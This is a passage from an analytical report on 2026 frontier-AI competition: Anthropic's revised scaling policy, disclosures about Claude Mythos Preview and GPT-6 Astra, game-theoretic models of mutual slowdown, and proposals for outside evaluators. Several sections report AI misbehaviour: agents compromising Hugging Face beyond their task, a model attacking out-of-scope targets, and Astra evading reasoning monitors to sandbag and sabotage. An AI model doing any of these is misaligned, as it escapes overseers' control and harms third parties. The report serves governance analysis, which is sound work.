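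Some work takes time however much AI labour is available. For example, officials from the United States and China would probably still have to meet and ratify an agreement themselves. Cotra therefore wants people to start early on building physical stockpiles and making the idea of such an agreement familiar. Outside groups also need a plan in case labs will not sell them their best models or computing power becomes too expensive. She suggests that a funder could buy chips or shares in companies such as Nvidia, which would gain value if computing became scarce.

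### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Cotra expected competition to keep labs from redirecting their AI labour, and competition was also Anthropic's main reason for changing its safety policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. But Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a rival was reaching a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

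The new version drops the pledge. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive says unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

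- It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

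Anthropic has made no promise to delay outside these situations. If it goes ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies this partly by the risk that rivals already pose, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

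In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is in the lead. This is too harsh on the policy as a whole, because Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that it would pause, and they would rather it be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep.

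In version 3.0 a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The promise to delay when in the lead could therefore start to apply around the time Cotra's window opens, or a little before. But the threshold is hard to apply. In July Anthropic added that a model would not cross it if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, keeping progress steady.

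### Ambiguous test results

Anthropic (2026) gave another reason for the change when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous level would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial has not settled the matter, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

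Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expects this ambiguity to last a long time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that if Anthropic paused alone in these circumstances, people would mostly think it was crying wolf. He can imagine situations where such a pause would be best, but does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance. His experience is evidence against expecting a lab to understand the risk once it has a powerful model to test. If AI speeds up research, new models will appear even sooner, and slow studies will be further out of date when they finish.

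Under the new policy, Anthropic has to wait if it clearly leads with a highly capable model and its results are ambiguous, because it cannot then argue strongly that it has contained the risk. The same results do not require it to wait if it is unsure of its lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment.

### When a lab misjudges its lead

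Suppose Lab A adopts the same rule and has a highly capable model that needs six months of safety work. The policy does not define a significant lead, so suppose Lab A sets the threshold at four months.

In the first case, Lab A thinks it is eight months ahead, but Lab B has an unreleased model and is only two months behind. Lab A begins the safety work. Two months later, Lab B releases an equivalent model without doing any safety work. Lab A's promise to delay no longer applies, and it must either finish the work while Lab B gets ahead or deploy with a third of it done. If Lab A had known its true lead, it could have spent those two months trying to get Lab B to agree to slow down.

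In the second case, Lab B is eight months behind but has told investors that its next model is a month away. Lab A believes this, concludes that it has no significant lead, and deploys immediately. Lab A could have finished all six months of safety work and still been two months ahead. Instead, it exposes people to an unsafe model eight months before Lab B could have built one.

If Lab A overestimates its lead, it finds out when Lab B releases its model, and can still change course. If Lab A underestimates its lead, it may find out only when Lab B's model fails to appear, and by then its own unsafe model is in use. Requiring clear evidence of a lead makes underestimating it more likely. A lab that wants to continue for commercial reasons also has a motive to believe that its rivals are close. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with the old policy, which gave Anthropic an incentive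 not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The rule also affects what happens when labs reveal their capabilities. If Lab B proves that it has a comparable model, Lab A is no longer bound by its promise to delay while it leads. Lab A would then have a reason to wait only if Lab B, and every other lab with a comparable model, also showed that its safeguards were strong. But a lab that is far behind gains time by proving that it is behind.

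Cotra guesses that the leading companies will be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins. If so, Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads would probably not apply when labs first have large amounts of AI labour to redirect. It could apply later, because Cotra thinks the gaps between companies may widen as progress accelerates. If AI makes progress ten times faster, a one-month lead equals ten months of progress at the old pace.

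## April to October 2026: labs that revealed powerful models before releasing them

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made three disclosures about powerful models they had not yet released. Neither company asked rivals to reveal anything in return, so the disclosures test only the part of Stein-Perlman's proposal about how a lab can prove what it has built. They provide little evidence about whether rivals would reciprocate.

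### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected that other developers, some of them possibly less careful, would soon have models with similar abilities.

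Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Google, which owns the rival lab Google DeepMind, could therefore use the model directly, but OpenAI was not among the named partners. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had released such models before.

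Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. The company described a few flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, one of them 27 years old. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can feasibly write a different text that produces the same code, so once Anthropic publishes the full description of a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that description on 7 April. A lab that wanted to disclose in stages could likewise publish hashes of its evidence first and reveal the evidence only when a rival revealed something too. But a hash does not prove that the model found a flaw by itself, or that there were thousands of flaws.

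The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, provides better evidence. AISI, a UK government body, had early access to the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

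AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That increase could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

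Rivals could learn more about Anthropic's lead from the AISI results than from a list of flaws, because AISI had given OpenAI's public models the same tests. The results did not cover OpenAI's unreleased models, so part of the lead that outsiders saw in April may have come from comparing Anthropic's unreleased model with models OpenAI had already released. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, sceptics note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. In AISI's May tests, however, the newer version of Mythos still did better than GPT-5.5.

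Anthropic invited other labs to help set security standards, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. It did not ask them whether they had a comparable model or when they expected to have one. It wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", which would not encourage a Chinese lab to reciprocate.

About a week later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security professionals, according to Foxxelabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). Claw Times, a news site, reports that OpenAI also restricted access to a later cyber model and to one for biology. OpenAI almost certainly didn't develop GPT-5.4-Cyber in a week, and neither report shows that it changed its plans because of Mythos Preview. Restricting access to a dangerous model also doesn't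 reveal to rivals what else a lab has.

Anthropic also had commercial motives. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division AWS, announced access for selected customers on the same day. Anthropic's announcement therefore advertised a product, and the company's caution, to some of the world's largest buyers of software. But the defensive motive is plausible too, because fixing a flaw before similar models spread does some good whatever rivals do. In October Anthropic announced three levels of access to its most capable models for vetted security professionals.

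### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI showed what its next model could do in mathematics before it warned about the model's cyber capabilities. On 1 August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results that it attributed to an internal version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that a few days earlier Anthropic had published cryptographic weaknesses found with Mythos Preview, and he called *Ten advances* "OpenAI's turn to flex". He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success.

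These results did not establish whether OpenAI had a lead, or how large it was. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Astra could do real mathematics but could not tell how far it surpassed Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American later reported that experts had found one of Astra's results less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

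The warning came on 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below.

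Kokotajlo had guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a capability three to nine months after they first have it. OpenAI announced this one within a day of deciding that Astra might have it. The warning contained no test scores, so rivals had to trust OpenAI's claim. But they could see that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, which it was less likely to do if it was exaggerating, because the pause held up its own work. OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

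OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and added more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and used far less text. In expert-led assessments, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. All of these results came from OpenAI, and rivals could not repeat its internal test.

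OpenAI also revealed results from Astra's safety tests. It had designed one test based on an earlier incident in which its AI agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack targets outside its task in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

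A rival training a similar model can act on a warning like this without knowing which lab is ahead. But OpenAI's description of what Astra could do in cyberattacks also indicated how far OpenAI had come. In models of AI races, such news can lead close rivals to cut corners.

OpenAI did not ask its rivals for anything in August or September, and it did not offer to delay Astra for longer if others slowed down. It was working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Common ratings could make the labs' safety claims easier to compare, but would not reveal which models they were holding back.

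OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it in the following days. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most powerful cyber capabilities. In those 27 days, rivals would have had time to answer a simple question about their own models, but without earlier preparation they probably would not have had time to agree on inspections or a mutual delay.

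Some heads of labs called for slower development in September, after OpenAI's warning, but this order of events does not show that the warning persuaded them or made any rival hurry.

OpenAI had other reasons to speak out. After the Hugging Face incident, it needed to convince the public that it could control its models, and in both August and September it pointed out that Astra had not been involved. A warning shortly before a launch that a model may be exceptionally capable is also good publicity. OpenAI almost certainly wanted customers to notice, given the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era".

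### The Navier–Stokes claim

Five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a better model. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) described an internal model, in training since 28 August, as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI said it wanted people to know how fast AI was improving and what its next models might be able to do. This is close to Stein-Perlman's idea of showing one's hand, except that OpenAI addressed everyone and asked for nothing in return.

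The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI published a proof that a fluid initially at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. This would settle the official problem, which allows such a force, but it leaves open what happens without a force.

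OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents, which could exchange messages within groups. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started, and Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mowshowitz estimated that the tokens would have cost a customer about $22 million, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026).

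OpenAI's account is also direct evidence of how a lab reacts to news about a rival. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. It says these rumours and the new model's sudden improvement inspired it to try the model on all the open ones. It later connected the rumours to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but not the Navier–Stokes problem.

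A false belief about what people at a rival lab had achieved therefore helped start a large effort within days. This resembles what the race models predict when a lab thinks it is behind. But OpenAI was already training the model, and nothing in its account suggests that the rumour made it train faster or spend less on safety. It says it kept the same monitoring and isolation as in its other evaluations. Better information might have prevented this sprint or led OpenAI to attempt the problem that Alpöge and Buckmaster had actually solved.

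The two sides then tried to coordinate and largely failed. OpenAI offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority, and let them see its prompts and later its proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises Buckmaster's account, in which OpenAI was willing to have him write a paper about its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because his employer was a competitor. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts he and Alpöge had entered into its coding tool, and says he got no answer.

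OpenAI denied the pair's allegations, as Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute was about credit for a theorem, and labs might behave better with more at stake. Still, the dispute suggests that talks about disclosure can break down over what each side has already learned from the other.

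### What people have verified since

The Lean check made mathematicians confident that the Navier–Stokes result was correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But a month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof differs from the written one. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires bounds on four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version requires bounds on five, so it proves less.

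They show how such differences arise with a simple example. They gave Astra an incorrect argument for a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct factorisation rather than following the argument, and Lean accepted its proof even though the user's argument was wrong.

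Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. The mismatch between the written proof and the code matters less to rivals than to mathematicians, because a valid proof of a famous open problem is strong evidence of capability, whichever version is right. Lean cannot verify how much of the work the model did without human help, or how much computing power it used.

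The same limits apply to the much larger set of results that OpenAI published on 6 October. It posted 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. The model's success rate can't be calculated by dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%), because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it found unimportant, and some published ones may be wrong.

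The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after identifying a sign error, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or repairable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

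OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI followed some of the group's guidelines but did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. It told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

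Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would help rivals too, because failures would give them some idea of the model's limits, while a list of successes shows only the least it can do. That may be why a lab would hesitate to publish its failures.

On 26 October OpenAI claimed another Millennium Prize result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page written proof while a committee of five outside physicists examined the work. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, as Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists had checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, and they published the code. They did not claim to fully understand the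 written proof.

The committee resembled an outside assessor that a lab might use to show a capability to rivals. It saw confidential material and told everyone else whether the main claim held up. However, OpenAI convened the committee, and a computer could do most of the checking using Lean. An assessor has no equivalent tool for checking whether a model is dangerous.

### How rivals and mathematicians responded

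Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances in mathematics when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The same day, he and Buckmaster published a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force.

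Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported confirming that the Lean versions accurately stated the actual problems. Another of the newspaper's articles, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, said specialists had certified the Riemann proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% certain it was correct.

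Alpöge and Buckmaster had worked on fluid equations for almost a year before OpenAI's September announcement, so their paper is not evidence that the announcement sped anyone up. These results also did not answer the questions Stein-Perlman's proposal would raise, such as what other models Anthropic had or how it would test them before release.

OpenAI gained prestige from its mathematical results, and Willison thinks it saw the rumour as a chance to demonstrate its latest model. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, suggested the October release could also shift public attention from the dispute with Alpöge and Buckmaster to what AI can do. The Association for Human Mathematics described the mass publication as a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop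 working with OpenAI.

The mathematical results also provide very little evidence about danger. Stein-Perlman worried in 2023 that some events would make AI's power obvious without making its risks obvious, and these results come close to that. A rival could conclude from them that OpenAI had improved its model quickly, but would find little reason in them to be more cautious. The announcements about Mythos Preview and Astra at least explained why rivals might want to be careful with similar models.

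The table compares the three disclosures with what the proposal requires.

| What the proposal requires | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Unreleased mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of capability that outsiders can check | Tests by AISI and use by partners, including Google | No scores in the first warning, then results from OpenAI's own tests and a promise of outside testing | Proofs that others can check, but no way to repeat how the model found them |
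| Evidence that the model could be dangerous | Yes, for cyberattacks | Yes, for cyberattacks and evading monitors | Very little |
| A clear request to rivals | None, only an invitation to help set standards | None, only joint work on rating jailbreaks | None to rival labs, only the offer of a joint announcement to Alpöge and Buckmaster |
| A reason for rivals to reveal something in return | None, because partners' access did not depend on disclosure | None | None beyond shared credit for a theorem |
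| Time to respond before general release | Open-ended, because Anthropic planned no general release | 27 days from the warning to the start of a staged release | Over two months, with the model still unreleased in late November |

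## July to December 2026: attempts at a mutual slowdown

The companies asked nothing of rivals in their 2026 disclosures, but their staff wanted a way for everyone to slow down together. On 28 July, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei was among the signatories. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

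The letter's starting point is similar to that of Cotra's account of crunch time. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this will speed up progress. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized the premise that progress may soon require a slowdown but no lab can risk slowing down alone.

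The letter showed each lab that many people at its rivals wanted the option of slowing down, though not what those rivals had built. If the labs are in a stag hunt, knowing that others want this option could make each lab more willing to be careful. But signing a letter requires little sacrifice, and most signatories don't decide when their company trains or releases a model.

Some of the people who do decide had already said something similar. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical paper dated three days after the letter, and try to work out why such an agreement is hard.

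### Two firms that would each stop if the other did

In the model, two firms develop a dangerous technology at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. While either firm is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and usually rises as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

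A firm that already knows its rival has stopped faces a simple choice. It should continue as long as progress raises its profit at a faster rate than the rate at which disaster threatens to end it. In one example, a firm that is level with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 80% a year, while the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by about half every year. The two rates become equal after about three and a half years. (Fudenberg and Koh don't specify a unit of time, so the years here are only for illustration.)

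If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. A firm that stops there knows that the other will see it stop and, as the only one still going, will want to stop too. Competition still pushes the technology further than a firm without a serious rival would take it. In the same example, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 years.

Fudenberg and Koh then let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet. A firm that stops first therefore risks both its rival getting further ahead during the delay and the disaster still happening. If news is slow enough, each firm's best response to a rival that keeps racing is to keep racing too.

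The main numerical example starts at a point where both firms would already be better off stopping together. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25% a year, and the firm discounts future profit at 10% a year. The hazard is constant at 1 per year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74.

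With these numbers, if each firm is certain that the other is rational, stopping first is worthwhile whenever news takes less than 15 years to arrive on average. Delay alone is therefore a minor obstacle, but it becomes a serious one when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop.

### Why faster news can first make things worse

Fudenberg and Koh represent this suspicion by supposing that each firm may be a "crazy type" that keeps going whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, and the firms' behavior depends on how high it is. The thresholds below follow from the paper's formulas, assuming that news takes two years to arrive on average.

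When trust is below about 9%, no rational firm ever stops, because its rival is too unlikely to follow to justify the lost profit. The disaster is then certain to happen eventually. Between about 9% and 17%, there are two possible outcomes. If each firm expects a rational rival to stop immediately, both do so, but if each expects the other to race, both race forever.

When trust (the probability that the rival is rational) is above about 17%, a firm would stop first if it thought that a rational rival was too likely to hold out. The chance that two rational firms race forever is therefore at most the square of a ratio, the threshold odds that the rival is rational divided by the actual odds. At 50% trust, the actual odds are 1 and the threshold odds are about 0.21, so two rational firms would race forever at most about 4% of the time.

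Faster news moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. The table shows why for a firm that thinks there is an 8.3% chance its rival is rational. The values are calculated from the paper's formulas and are again in years of current profit.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Stop at an agreed moment | Break the agreement and wait for news that the rival has stopped | Stop first while the rival waits | Race forever |
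|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of four years, a firm does better to keep an agreement to stop together than to break it, because waiting for confirmation would expose it to disaster for too long. With a delay of one year, the exposure is short enough that a rational firm would wait past the agreed moment to see its rival stop. The rival would do the same, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first isn't worthwhile yet either, since 1.07 is less than 1.18. Every possible outcome is now a race to disaster, although the firms are better informed than before.

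With a delay of six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile. In this example, the agreement fails when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it falls below about 7 months. If the unit of time were a month instead of a year, the danger would be far more immediate, and these limits would be about 2.3 months and 17 days.

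Even in the last row, with 8.3% trust and a six-month delay, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%. Raising trust to 50% lowers that limit to less than 1%, so more trust helps much more here than slightly faster news.

Firms in this example need little trust in each other because the danger is so extreme that a firm loses little by stopping alone. Even if news arrived instantly, a firm would need about 5% trust to stop first. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, which means a 45% chance of disaster in the first year, it would need about 13%. Labs that think the danger is smaller would need more trust in each other.

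### What the model implies for real labs

In the model, both firms start level and progress at a known speed, so each always knows how capable its rival must be if the rival is still developing. Each firm wants to know whether its rival has stopped, and a demonstration of a powerful AI system would not show that. The demonstrations of Mythos Preview and Astra showed that Anthropic and OpenAI had advanced, but gave little indication of whether either would stop. To show that it had stopped, a lab would need to let someone see its training runs and how it was using its computing power.

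A demonstration could still help indirectly by convincing rivals that the lab takes the danger seriously and is more likely to stop. An announcement followed quickly by a commercial release may have the opposite effect. OpenAI's pause in August covered only some of its work on Astra, and the release began within a month.

That pause also differs from a stop in the model because OpenAI could reverse it. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so could let them stop earlier than in the main model, but that similar threats could also prolong the race. They also consider a danger that persists after development ends, for example from a system still in use. In that case, a firm has a reason to stop only if going further would add to the risk. A high but constant risk cannot stop the race, because the firm faces it whether or not it stops.

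Two other papers from 2026 both treat the size of the danger as important, but emphasise different effects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can choose any speed between a complete pause and a full race, and change it at any time. The risk depends on how far the leading technology has moved beyond what is safe. When the danger is low, two firms that are level on the boundary of safety cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When it is intermediate, both racing and going slowly are self-sustaining, and when it is high, only going slowly is self-sustaining. This is more hopeful than the low-trust case in *Racing to Ruin*, but the comparison assumes that each firm reasons about the other as a rational competitor.

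*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a racing lab undervalues delay. In its main case, three labs race and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A racing lab then accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the hazard by 8.3% a month. Under a common rule for all labs, a reduction of about 0.25%, one thirty-third as large, would be enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, a racing lab requires a reduction of 1.7%, still about seven times as much as under a common rule.

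Greater danger can both make a joint slowdown easier to sustain and widen the gap between what labs do alone and what they would choose together. The 75% estimate is far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, and labs that accept the lower figures may see little reason to bargain.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone well beyond their task. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, similar agents might be able to create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

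He was not asking labs to stop training models. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used it for work on alignment and testing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the lab follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
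- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which he expected to be much harder. He did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on its access to advanced chips.

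Amodei expected voluntary standards to work better once permanent evaluators could verify compliance. In terms of Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators could report that a lab had slowed down, which published test scores can't show. Evaluators could also make a lab's promise more believable before the lab had to act on it.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other labs did. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Within days, two close rivals had made matching promises about transparency, which was more than any earlier disclosure had achieved, but they had not made matching promises to slow down.

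Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier lab, supported the call. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse, but not a danger that comes from developing the technology, as in *Racing to Ruin*. It would also leave rivals knowing less about each other.

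Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry should not regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rivals had reason to notice this, because if every lab slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. The leader's call to slow down may therefore be sincere and still serve its interests. That is a reason to let someone else set the limits, but it does not show that the limits the leader proposes would be wrong.

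Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

### Evaluators inside the labs

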